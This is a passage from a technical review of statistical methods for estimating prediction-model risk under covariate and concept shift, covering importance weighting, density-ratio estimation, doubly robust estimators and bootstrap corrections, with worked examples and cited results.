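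The missing inputs also make the typical estimate too low. Without any input above 2.5, the weights in the line example average about 0.7 instead of 1, so the weighted error is about 30% too low. The rare sample that does contain such an input gives an estimate that is much too high.

Kouw and Loog simulated a classification problem with one normally distributed input, whose standard deviation was 0.75 in the source and 1 in the target. For each sample size from 2 to 64, they drew 10,000 samples and calculated the weighted risk of a fixed linear classifier. Most samples gave an estimate below the true risk, and a few gave one far above it. With two observations per sample, about twice as many estimates fell below their average as above it.

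They then chose the classifier's slope by minimizing the weighted risk. The best slope for the target is 0.56. With two observations, the samples with below-average risk gave slopes that were too high by about 1, and the remaining samples gave slopes that were too low by about 2. With 32 or more observations, the difference had nearly disappeared. That threshold is specific to this mild shift, where E_S[r²] is only 1.6. In the line example, the asymmetry would persist in samples of many thousands.

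### Normalising, clipping and flattening

Normalising the weights means dividing by their sum rather than by n. Unlike some other ways to control the weights, it still estimates the target risk, with a bias that vanishes in large samples. It also removes the 30% shortfall caused by weights that average 0.7. Under log loss, changing the units of y adds a constant to every loss. The normalised estimate changes by exactly that constant, as it should, whereas the unnormalised one changes by the constant times the average weight. Normalising is nearly always worthwhile, although it gives up IWCV's exact unbiasedness.

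Clipping replaces every ratio above a ceiling D with D, and flattening raises the ratio to a power γ below 1. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies such measures by showing that, for bounded losses, the second moment of a learned ratio controls the variance of the weighted loss. However, the normalised estimate then approaches the risk under a distribution between source and target instead of the target risk. With flattening, that distribution's density is proportional to the source density to the power 1 − γ times the target density to the power γ.

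For example, if the true relation is the slight curve 0.1x² and the model is the flat line that fits the source best, the model's true squared error in the target is 1.34.

| Normalised weights | Mean input they represent | Effective observations out of 100 | Squared error the estimate approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 1.02 |
| r to the power 0.5 | 1 | 37 | 1.07 |
| r clipped at 20 | 1.7 | 11 | 1.13 |
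| r | 2 | 1.8 | 1.34 |

Clipping the ratio at 20 affects only inputs above 2.5, fewer than 1% of source observations, but it removes most of the misfit from the risk estimate. If the weights are not normalised, the clipped estimate approaches 0.92, which is less than the noise variance of 1.

Evaluating a model with flattened or clipped weights estimates its risk on a population other than the target. That may be the best one can do, but the reported result should then specify that population. If the weights are clipped at a ceiling that rises slowly with n, the bias disappears in the limit. Flattening the weights in the fit doesn't change the target population, because the exponent λ only selects a model, which can still be evaluated with full weights.

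### Errors in an estimated ratio

Let m(x) be the model's expected loss at input x. If an estimate r̂ replaces the true ratio, the expected value of the weighted average changes by

E_S[(r̂ − r)L] = E_S[(r̂ − r)m(x)].

More labelled data will not reduce this bias. In the school-language example, the pupils who speak another language at home make up 20% of the source, with a ratio of 2.5 and an average loss of 2. If we estimate their ratio as 2.0, the bias is 0.2 × (−0.5) × 2 = −0.2, and the estimated risk is 1.3 instead of 1.5. Normalising raises the estimate to 1.44.

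Normalising helps because, if r̂ averages 1 over the source, subtracting a constant from m leaves the bias unchanged. Errors in the ratio therefore bias the estimate only to the extent that they correlate with the loss. When the model is correct and the noise is constant, even a poor ratio adds little bias. Suppose that in the line example we know the inputs are normal with variance 1 but estimate the target mean from 100 unlabelled inputs as 1.9, one standard error too low. For the flat line and the curved relation, this lowers the expected estimate by about 0.05. Even with the exact ratio, the estimate from 100 labelled observations has a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the variance caused by the weights is a much bigger problem.

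Estimating two separate densities is riskier if their form is unknown. In *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016), Kouw and Loog describe a small sample of target inputs that happen to lie close together. The estimated target density is then a narrow spike, and the weights become extremely large.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, avoid the separate densities. Their Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) models the ratio itself as a sum of bell-shaped functions,

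r̂(x) = Σₗ αₗ exp(−‖x − cₗ‖²/(2b²)), with αₗ ≥ 0.

The centres cₗ are target inputs, since the ratio tends to be large where target inputs are common. Multiplying r̂ by the source density gives an estimate of the target density, and KLIEP minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true target density to this estimate. Only the term −E_T[log r̂] depends on r̂, so KLIEP chooses the αₗ to maximize the average of log r̂ over the target inputs, subject to r̂ averaging 1 over the source inputs. Without this constraint, making r̂ larger everywhere would improve the objective indefinitely. The optimization is convex, so gradient ascent finds the global solution.

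To choose the width b, KLIEP leaves out some of the target inputs, estimates the ratio from the rest and averages log r̂ over the inputs left out. It selects the width with the highest average. This requires no outputs and uses the whole source sample. The width needs a separate criterion because ordinary cross-validation of the prediction model would measure the wrong risk, and IWCV would need the ratio that b helps to estimate.

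The convergence proofs assume that the true ratio lies between two positive constants, but in the line example it ranges from zero to infinity. A finite sum of bell curves is bounded and falls to zero far from its centres, so KLIEP will understate the largest weights. This makes the estimate more stable, but it also implicitly clips the weights.

Another common method trains a classifier to distinguish target inputs from source inputs. If q(x) is the estimated probability that x came from the target, the estimated density ratio is q(x)/(1 − q(x)), multiplied by the number of source inputs and divided by the number of target inputs. This estimate grows without bound as q(x) approaches 1.

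Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, develop a method specifically for unbounded ratios. It starts from the relative ratio

φ(x) = r(x)/(αr(x) + 1 − α),

the target density divided by a mixture of the two densities in which the target has weight α. This never exceeds 1/α, so a kernel method can estimate it. They cut the estimate off slightly below 1/α and convert it back with r̂ = (1 − α)φ̂/(1 − αφ̂).

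Their error bound depends on how many moments of the ratio are finite. If E_S[rᵏ] is finite, the root-mean-square error of r̂ over the source is at most of order

N^(−a(1 − 4/k)),

where N is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a is between 1/4 and 1/2, depending on the smoothness of φ. The theorem allows any k above 2, but the bound shrinks with N only if k exceeds 4. For normal inputs with variance 1 in the source, that would require a target variance below 4/3. (The theorem also assumes a bounded region of inputs, so normal inputs only illustrate the moment condition.)

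The method also needs many unlabelled inputs. For a near-optimal weighted regression on n labelled observations, the theory requires up to about n² unlabelled inputs from each distribution, even if all moments are finite. Ignoring constants, that is up to a million for 1,000 labelled observations. Liu and colleagues argue that unlabelled data are often cheap enough for this, which is plausible for web text but less so for data on hospital patients.

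### Matching moments instead

One can also skip the ratio and look for weights that make the source resemble the target in the respects that matter for the loss. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, choose a vector of features Φ(x), such as the inputs and their squares. Among all weights that give Φ the same average in the weighted source sample as in the target sample, they take those closest to equal weights in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution has the form

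wᵢ = exp(ξᵀΦ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(ξᵀΦ(xⱼ)),

where ξ has one entry for each feature and minimizes a convex function.

This is enough if the expected loss m(x) is a constant plus a linear combination of the features. The weighted average of m over the source inputs then equals its average over the target inputs, even if the weights are very different from the density ratio. For a correct linear model with constant noise variance, the expected squared error is quadratic in the inputs, so matching means, variances and covariances is enough, as it is for the trace term.

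Matching too few moments can fail badly. Amoukou and colleagues give an example with target inputs at −2 and 2 and weighted source inputs at −1 and 1, each with probability one half. The flat line at 0.1 fits the curve 0.1x² perfectly at −1 and 1 but has a squared error of 0.09 at −2 and 2. Matching the mean would not reveal this error because both means are zero.

They created 292 shifts from three tabular data sets and estimated the target error of a boosted-tree model. The features were indicators for ten bins of each input and of the model's prediction. The table gives the mean absolute difference between estimated and true error, with the shifts grouped by how much the model's error rose or fell in the target.

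| Method | Fell by 0.075 to 0.149 | Fell by up to 0.075 | Rose by up to 0.106 | Rose by 0.106 to 0.211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching binned features | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Matching means only | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.111 |
| Ratio from a classifier | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

Binned matching clearly did best of these three, and matching only the means was useless for the harmful shifts. But the design favoured bins, because the true ratio was zero on one side of a split in a single input and constant on the other. Each target contained only cases on one side of the split, and each source contained all the cases on the other side plus a tenth of those on the target's side. On census data from different states and years, where the shifts were natural, every method had larger errors. When the model's error rose by 0.24 to 0.34, binned matching was off by 0.055 on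 average and the classifier by 0.167.

Moment matching still gives extreme weights if the shift is extreme. In the line example, matching the mean in large samples leads to exactly the weights exp(2x − 2), with the same effective sample size as before. In about one in ten samples of size 100, every source input lies below 2, so no weights can produce an average of 2. Amoukou and colleagues then match the nearest average that the source inputs can produce. This gives an answer, but the failure to match the target mean is also useful information, because it shows that the target lies at the edge of the source data.

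### Target inputs that the source never produces

Suppose 20% of target pupils attend a kind of school that does not occur in the source population. The average loss is 3 for them and 1.5 for the other target pupils, so the target risk is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. The weighted source losses average 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, as if the loss on the missing pupils were zero. Normalising the weights raises the estimate to 1.5, as if the missing pupils had the same average loss as the others. Neither estimate uses any data on the missing pupils, and a larger source sample would not provide any.

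If the loss is bounded, the target risk can still be bounded when part of the target is missing from the source. For example, if 20% of the target is missing and the misclassification rate is 10% on the rest, the overall rate lies between 8% and 28%. Log loss has no upper limit, so it gives no such range. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate the missing share when a single category is absent, but with many continuous inputs it is much harder to tell which inputs are missing.

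The Fisher-information route still gives an answer because it extrapolates. In the earlier straight-line example, where the source and target inputs don't overlap, XAIC is still easy to calculate, whereas IWCV gives every source observation a weight of zero. A subject-matter reason to believe that the line continues into the target region can justify using XAIC's answer, but a good fit to the source data is not enough.

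### Doubly robust estimation

If the expected loss m(x) varies smoothly, one can estimate it by regressing the held-out losses on the inputs and then average the predictions m̂ over the target inputs. This needs no density ratio but depends entirely on the regression. A doubly robust estimator corrects the regression with weighted residuals:

R̂_DR = (1/n′) Σⱼ m̂(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ r̂(xᵢ)[Lᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)],

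where x′ⱼ are the n′ target inputs and Lᵢ are the source losses. For fixed r̂ and m̂, taking expectations gives a bias of

E_S[(r̂ − r)(m − m̂)].

This bias is zero if either estimate is right, and a product of two small errors if both are slightly wrong. Suppose the regression predicts a loss of 1.8 instead of 2 for the pupils whose ratio we estimated as 2.0 instead of 2.5. Weighting alone is off by −0.2 and the regression alone by −0.1, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.2 × (−0.5) × 0.2 = −0.02. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the bias becomes negligible compared with ordinary sampling error. Flexible machine-learning methods can often achieve that, provided r̂ and m̂ are fitted on separate data.

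Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) tested a doubly robust estimator in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*. They used it to estimate the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, of a logistic regression that omitted the quadratic effects in the true relation. Using the source data alone gave a score 12% too low. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when either the ratio model or the loss model was correct, and biased when both were wrong. With flexible models for both, its bias was 1.1%.

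They also evaluated a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The source was a screening trial with 25,825 participants, and the target was the US population eligible for screening, represented by 189 people in a national health survey. The estimated Brier score was 0.052 with weighting (standard error 0.0075), 0.049 with the loss regression (0.0049) and 0.049 with the doubly robust estimator (0.0067). All three were well above the score in the trial. Their agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show which estimate is best because the true value is unknown.

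In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) extend the method to source data in which some outcomes are missing, for example because doctors ordered a test only for certain patients. Their estimator also weights each observed loss by the inverse of its probability of being observed. If every source outcome is observed, the estimator reduces to the formula above. They trained a model on one hospital's intensive-care patients and estimated its risk in three hospitals with different patient populations, using simulated outcomes so that the true risk was known. The doubly robust estimator had the least bias in all three, while plain weighting was significantly biased.

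The doubly robust estimator's advantage over Morrison and colleagues' estimator comes from the missing outcomes, so for a fully labelled source the relevant comparison is with plain weighting. In a separate simulation, Ulichney and Coston made the density ratio increasingly unstable. The doubly robust estimator again had the smallest bias and root-mean-square error, although their theory assumes a bounded ratio.

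The estimator still cannot make up for an effective sample size of 2. The regression removes the part of the loss that the inputs predict, but the weights still multiply the rest. In the line example with a correct model, even a perfect loss regression lowers the standard deviation of the estimate only from about 1.3 to about 1.0. Where source and target don't overlap, there are no residuals to correct the regression, so the estimate there is pure extrapolation. When the shift is this extreme, the loss regression alone may well be more accurate, as its smaller standard error in the lung-cancer study suggests, but if the regression is wrong, nothing corrects the estimate.

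## What if the noise or the input-output relation differs in the target?

Van Ommen's XAIC estimates the target risk only if the true parameter has the same average log loss on source and target inputs. Covariate shift alone can violate this condition, because the output can be noisier at some inputs than at others. If the input-output relation changes, every correction described so far can fail, including those that use the density ratio.

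### Irreducible loss in classification

In a logistic model, the irreducible loss at an input is the entropy of the outcome there, −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π), where π is the true probability. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 nats where the log-odds are 0 (π = 0.5) and 0.19 nats where they are 3 (π = 0.95). Moving all the inputs from log-odds of 0 to log-odds of 3 therefore lowers the irreducible part of the risk by 0.50 nats, however large the training sample.

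Suppose a logistic regression has an intercept and one yes/no input, which separates clear cases (log-odds 3) from borderline ones (log-odds 0). Clear cases make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so the irreducible loss averages 0.291 in the source and 0.593 in the target. The trace term is 0.2/0.8 + 0.8/0.2 = 4.25. With 1,000 source observations, XAIC's whole penalty is only 6.25/2,000 = 0.003 per observation. XAIC's estimate of the target risk averages 0.293, but the true value is 0.595. If the source and target were swapped, XAIC would overestimate the target risk by about the same amount.

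This error does less harm when XAIC is used only to rank models. All candidates that contain the true distribution of y given x have the same irreducible loss at every input, so the error is 0.301 for each and cancels in the comparison. It does not cancel between a correct model and a wrong one, such as the intercept-only model, which has a log loss of 0.40 in the source and 0.90 in the target. XAIC therefore estimates that adding the yes/no input lowers the loss by about 0.11, when the reduction in the target is 0.31.

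As with LOO, we can estimate the missing difference from the model's predicted probabilities. In the example, adding their average entropy over the target inputs and subtracting their average entropy over the training inputs raises XAIC's estimate to 0.594. This is still off by 0.001 because noise in the fitted probabilities lowers their entropy on average.

In a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, the training loss equals the average entropy of the fitted probabilities over the training inputs. The repair subtracts that entropy, which cancels the training loss and leaves the predicted entropy on the target inputs plus the penalty. The observed outcomes then affect the estimate only through the coefficients, so the estimate can be too low when the model is overconfident. If the model predicts 0.95 for a group in which the true probability is 0.85, the predicted entropy is 0.20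 but the actual log loss is 0.49.

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses the same entropy to identify which inputs have made a deployed model less confident. It also notes that performance can be estimated without labels only under additional constraints on the shift. IWCV needs no entropy correction because it weights the observed losses. Its effective sample size in this example is 308 out of 1,000, so it would be the safer choice.

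### Unequal noise in regression

For normally distributed outputs with variance σ²(x), the irreducible log loss is ½ log(2πe σ²(x)). Quadrupling the variance adds 0.69 nats if the model accounts for the change. If the model assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance rises from 1 to 4 in the target, the log loss rises by (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 nats.

Noise variance in the target adds directly to the squared error there. In the earlier example, a straight line is fitted to 100 observations with inputs centred on 0 and used on inputs centred on 2. If the noise variance is 0.5 + 0.5x² instead of 1, it still averages 1 in the source but averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 in the target. The unequal noise also makes the slope less precise, which raises the estimation error in the target from 0.06 to 0.11. The expected squared error there is therefore 3.11, while XAIC's estimate averages 1.05.

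As in classification, the extra noise is the same for every candidate regression, so it cancels in comparisons of their squared errors. Estimating its level requires a model of the variance. One can regress the squared residuals on x² and average the fitted variances over the target inputs. With 100 observations, however, this estimate of 3 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 according to large-sample theory, because most source inputs lie where the noise is small. The estimate also depends on the variance continuing to grow the same way outside the range of the source data.

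### When the relation itself changes

Now let the distribution of y given x differ between source and target. Write m_S(x) for the fitted model's expected loss at x under the source relation and m_T(x) for its expected loss under the target relation. Where the source covers the target inputs,

R_T(θ̂) = E_T[m_S(x)] + E_T[m_T(x) − m_S(x)].

XAIC and IWCV estimate the first term, the target risk under covariate shift, but leave out the second, a remainder. In the school-language example, half of the target pupils speak another language at home, and the model's average loss on such pupils is 2 in the source. If that loss is 3 in the target, perhaps because schools there offer less language support, the true target risk is 2.0, but weighting the source losses still gives 1.5.

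This remainder cannot be determined from unlabelled target inputs. Two target populations can have identical inputs even if only one shares the source's input-output relation. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data would look the same in both cases, so any estimate computed from them would be the same too. This applies to the trace term and the density ratio, neither of which depends on the target outputs. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help either, because it estimates the expected loss from source outputs.

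The remainder can be negative. If the model is correct for the source, its remainder in log loss at θ₀ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target relation to the source relation, plus the change in the outcome's entropy. For example, if the probability for the clear cases rises from 0.95 to 0.99 in the target, the old model's predictions are no longer correct, but its log loss on those cases falls from 0.19 to 0.08 because the outcomes are easier to predict.

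In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (2025), Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn derive the exact effect on ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of a linear model towards zero. They split the error above the noise into bias and variance. Without shrinkage, the variance is the trace term times σ²/n, and a change in the true coefficients leaves it unaffected. The change enters only through the bias. As n grows, the excess error approaches

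(β_T − β_S)ᵀ E_T[xxᵀ] (β_T − β_S),

where β_S and β_T are the true coefficients in the source and target. In the line example, raising the intercept by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error, compared with the 0.04 that separates XAIC from AIC.

More source data can make target predictions worse. Nguyen and colleagues show this for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, with the amount of shrinkage tuned to the source. If the target coefficients are 0.4 times the source ones, always predicting zero gives an excess error of 0.16 times the squared length of β_S, compared with 0.36 times for the fit from unlimited source data. XAIC's penalty would fall towards zero as the added source data made target predictions worse.

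The remainder can be identifiable under a different assumption. If class shares change but the inputs within each class keep their distribution, we can work out the new shares from the unlabelled inputs. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) extends this idea to shifts in the labels and only a few inputs. Its algorithm did not perform well in Amoukou and colleagues' experiments with linear models, even when only a few inputs shifted and the relation stayed the same. Its power to detect performance changes was about 0.14, compared with 0.85 for their moment-matching method. The larger difficulty is that unlabelled data alone are rarely enough to establish which assumption is right.

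### How much of a real shift do the inputs explain?

Multi-site replication projects provide unusually good evidence because many laboratories run the same experiment on different populations. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analyzed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The data came from the Pipeline project on moral judgement and from Many Labs 1, which repeated well-known findings in social science. For each pair of sites, they used the outcomes and covariates from one site, but only the covariates from the other, to predict the second site's result, usually an average treatment effect. The covariates were demographic, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

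Jin and colleagues constructed 95% prediction intervals and checked how often these contained the result at the second site. Intervals that ignored the shift covered too few results, and so did intervals that adjusted for the covariates with a doubly robust estimator or with weights that balanced the two samples. Adjustment sometimes made coverage worse because it understated the remaining uncertainty. They also cite Lu and colleagues' study of welfare-to-work experiments, in which changes in the covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

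These studies concern treatment effects rather than the risk of a prediction model. For prediction, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed a way to divide a change in risk between the two kinds of shift, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Their method compares m_S and m_T on a shared distribution of inputs, concentrated where both source and target have data:

R_T − R_S = {E_C[m_S] − E_S[m_S]} + E_C[m_T − m_S] + {E_T[m_T] − E_C[m_T]},

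where E_C is an average over the shared distribution. The middle term measures the change in y given x, and the other two measure the effect of moving the inputs. The method needs labels from the target.

To show how an omitted variable can change the distribution of y given x, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from census data in West Virginia, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the drop to a change in y given x. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people who look alike on the remaining variables have different chances of employment in the two states. Adding education raised the Maryland accuracy to 70%.

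*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the decomposition to census and traffic data. The table shows seven of the paper's shifts. R² measures how well a model's source accuracy predicted its target accuracy across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to y given x | R² |
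|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

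They created the shift in the last row by resampling Californians by age. Among 169 pairs of populations with an accuracy drop of more than 8 points, changes in y given x accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of cases (80% in their introduction). This is strong evidence that large failures on tabular data usually involve more than covariate shift. But selecting pairs with large drops probably exaggerates how common such changes are, and the result may not hold for images or text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

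Adding missing input variables can turn part of a change in the input-output relation back into covariate shift. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added a variable for English-language ability, the drop in performance from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. *When Shift Happens* (2025) found changes in both the inputs and the relation in eight other tabular data sets, and interpreted them as signs of unrecorded variables whose distribution had shifted. That is plausible, but a difference in how the outcome was measured could produce the same pattern.

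### Using the visible shift to bound the rest

Jin and colleagues argue that covariates can help predict the size of the unexplained part of the difference between populations, even when they explain little of the difference. They measure the covariate shift by t, the root mean square difference between the source and target means of the covariates, in source standard deviations. They measure the conditional shift by the part of the change in the average outcome that the covariates don't explain, divided by the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in the source. In most pairs of sites, the conditional shift was smaller than t.

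This is compatible with covariates that explain little. If they account for 10% of the variance of an outcome whose standard deviation is 1, the explained part has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the unexplained part 0.95. If each part then shifts by 0.1 of its own standard deviation, the mean outcome changes by 0.032 through the covariates and by 0.095 through the unexplained part.

The bound gives an interval equal to the covariate-adjusted estimate plus or minus t times the unexplained standard deviation. This interval reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses without using any target outcomes. Worst-case bounds also reached 95% coverage, but their intervals were much wider.

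We can apply the same formula to a model's loss. Suppose the input means differ by 0.1 standard deviations and the noise is normal with variance 1, which gives the squared error an unexplained standard deviation of 1.41. The target risk would then have a margin of 0.14 on either side. Jin and colleagues did not test the method on prediction risk, so this margin is better treated as a rough indication than as a 95% interval.

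Jin and colleagues justify this theoretically with a model in which many small, unrelated influences make some kinds of people slightly more common and others slightly less common. Since these influences have no preferred direction, they disturb observed and unobserved characteristics to a similar extent. This assumption is reasonable for laboratories that try to follow the same protocol, but less so when one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people, an exception the paper mentions. A hospital that changes how it records a diagnosis could drastically alter the input-output relation without changing the distribution of the inputs.

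Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, allow for a systematic covariate shift alongside the random one. They correct the systematic part by weighting and treat the random part as additional variance. If the shift is purely random, the difference between the source and target sample means of any quantity has variance

(1/n + 1/n′ + δ²) × (the variance of that quantity),

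where δ² measures the strength of the random shift. It is the same for every quantity, so the covariates alone can provide an estimate. If the squared standardized differences average 0.01 and both samples contain 1,000 observations, δ² is about 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008. For a squared error with variance 2, the random shift then gives the target risk a standard deviation of √0.016 = 0.13. Sampling error in the source average adds only 0.04. A larger source sample would reduce the sampling error but not the 0.13.

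Under this model, matching the covariates exactly can be counterproductive because the weights follow random fluctuations. Jin and Rothenhäusler instead combine predictions from the source and target samples, and add weights only for the systematic part. Their method had a lower mean squared error than standard weighting on three multi-site data sets. They estimate average outcomes rather than model risk, but the result suggests caution about weighting away every small difference between source and target.

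Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, measure both shifts even when the source and target inputs do not overlap. Their method pairs source inputs with target inputs to minimize the total distance plus a penalty that spreads the pairing out. The average distance between paired inputs measures the covariate shift, and the average distance between their output distributions measures the concept shift. The target error is at most the source error plus a constant times each shift, if the model and loss change at a limited rate.

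This concept shift differs from the remainder above because it can be positive even when the input-output relation has not changed. For example, if source and target follow the same line with nonzero slope b, and the target inputs are 2 units higher, the paired outputs differ by about 2b on average. Estimating this concept shift also requires labelled target data, which could be used to estimate the target risk directly.

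### What a few target labels can test

Suppose someone labels k randomly chosen target observations that were not used to fit the model. Their average loss is an unbiased estimate of that model's target risk, with a standard error of s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the loss. This estimate doesn't require a density ratio, a correct model or any assumption about the relation between x and y.

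Under an extreme shift, even a few labelled target observations can estimate the risk about as precisely as weighting. In the line example with a correct model, IWCV based on 100 source observations has a standard deviation of about 1.3, compared with about 1.1 for the average squared error on two labelled target observations.

To test whether covariate shift is an adequate description, one can compare the average target loss with the corrected estimate from the source. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect a remainder Δ with 80% probability, the required number of labels is about

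k = (1.96 + 0.84)² s²/Δ² = 7.8 s²/Δ².

If the noise is normal with variance 1, s² is about 2 for squared error. Detecting a remainder of 0.5 then takes about 63 labels, and detecting one of 0.1 takes nearly 1,600. By a similar calculation for classification, detecting a fall in accuracy from 82% to 74% takes about 200 labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a drop of about this size as their threshold.

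The formula assumes that the corrected estimate is exact. If the estimate has a standard error e, a remainder smaller than about 2.8e can't be detected reliably, however many target labels are available. XAIC has a standard error of 0.14 in the line example, so the limit is about 0.4. The cause of a difference is also uncertain, because misspecification or an incorrect estimate of the irreducible loss could produce one even if the relation is unchanged.

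Signed residuals can detect a change in the relation with far fewer labels than the loss. If the intercept rises by 0.2, the average residual moves by 0.2, but the squared error rises by only 0.04. When the source sample is large enough that error in the fitted line is negligible, detecting this change takes about 200 labels with the average residual and about 9,800 with the loss. Regressing the target residuals on the inputs can also reveal a changed slope. But the flat line fitted to the curve 0.1x² has an average residual of 0.4 in the target even though the relation hasn't changed, so a nonzero average residual must also be compared with source observations at similar inputs.

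An average over the whole target can hide a serious change in a small group. If the squared error rises by 1 in a group that makes up 10% of the target, the overall remainder is 0.1, and detecting it again requires nearly 1,600 randomly chosen labels. About 16 labels from the group itself would be enough. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) develops tests that first check whether any subgroup has a large change in performance, and then whether a shift in particular variables explains it.

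Target labels can also improve the model. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), studied shifts between US states in three census data sets, with 2,550 source-target pairs in each. They converted each person's record into a text description, used a language model to turn it into a numerical vector, and trained a small neural network on the vectors. For predicting public health insurance, further training on 32 labelled target observations improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. They used another 32 labelled observations to choose the model settings. Once labels have helped to fit or select a model, its average loss on them is no longer an unbiased estimate of its target risk, so the final evaluation needs separate labels.

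## What replaces the formulas for penalised models, singular models and neural networks?

The expansion behind XAIC and Shimodaira's criterion makes three assumptions about the fit. First, the gradient of the training loss is zero at θ̂, so the estimate scatters around the best parameter. Penalised regression violates this assumption. Second, the number of parameters p stays fixed while n grows, so the curvature of the training loss approaches I_S. This fails for a model with about as many parameters as observations. Third, I_S is invertible, which is not true of singular models, where different parameter values can give the same predictions. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions.

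### Shrinkage and the parametric bootstrap

A penalised fit minimizes the training loss plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pulls the estimate towards zero. In the earlier model with one slope and noise variance 1, x² averages 1 in the source and 4 in the target. If the true slope is 1 and a lasso fitted to 100 observations lowers the estimate by 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01, the same as the variance. The target multiplies both by 4, so the expected excess squared error is 0.08. The trace term accounts only for the variance, which contributes 0.04. The other 0.04 comes from the bias and remains as n grows if the amount of shrinkage doesn't fall.

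Xu and Tibshirani replace the formula with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model. Their direct estimator works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the source data and estimate the noise variance.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate new outputs at the training inputs and at the target inputs.
3. Apply the same fitting procedure to the simulated training outputs.
4. Calculate the loss of this new fit on the simulated target outputs.
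5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the losses.

Step 3 repeats the whole original procedure, including shrinkage and variable selection. Step 4 then measures the effect on target predictions without a Taylor expansion.

Their second estimator starts from an estimate of the in-sample error. For least squares this is Mallows' Cp, and for the lasso it is the same formula with the number of nonzero coefficients in place of p. The estimator then adds the simulated difference between the new fit's error at the target inputs and its error at the training inputs. (The printed algorithm scores the original fit instead of the new one, which would make this difference zero on average. The proof that the estimator is unbiased for least squares uses the new fit.)

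For least squares, one can skip the simulation. The new fits scatter around θ̂ with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, whatever the value of θ̂, so with enough repetitions the direct estimate is

σ̂²(1 + κ/n),

where κ is XAIC's trace term for the actual inputs. The second estimator gives RSS/n + σ̂²(p + κ)/n, which is XAIC on the scale of squared errors. Xu and Tibshirani estimate the noise variance as σ̂² = RSS/(n − p), and substituting this makes the two expressions equal. For least squares, then, both bootstrap estimators are a longer route to XAIC.

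The lasso needs more care because the simulation treats the shrunken coefficients as the truth. If the lasso has wrongly set a small coefficient to zero, the simulated outputs don't depend on that input, and the estimate leaves out the error this causes in the target. Xu and Tibshirani propose two remedies. One is to simulate from a relaxed lasso, which shrinks the selected coefficients less. The other multiplies the final estimate by

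‖θ̂‖² / (average of ‖θ̂⁽ᵇ⁾‖²),

where θ̂⁽ᵇ⁾ are the coefficients of the new fits. This multiplication is crude because it inflates the noise variance along with the shrinkage bias. In the example with one slope, the two estimators average 1.09 and 1.08 without it, close to the true error of 1.08. With it, both rise to about 1.35.

### How well the bootstrap did

In the least-squares simulation, the source had 100 observations of ten standard normal inputs, and the target had 1,000 observations whose inputs were N(2, 2). Cross-validation's average signed error was 0.77 times the mean test error, compared with about 0.065 times for both bootstrap estimators. The table adds the results for the lasso and for lasso-penalised logistic regression, all as fractions of the mean test error.

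| Model and number of inputs | Signed error: cross-validation | Signed error: direct | Signed error: second estimator | Absolute error: cross-validation | Absolute error: second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 10 | 0.77 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Lasso, 10 | 0.45 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Lasso, 50 | 0.48 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Logistic, 10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
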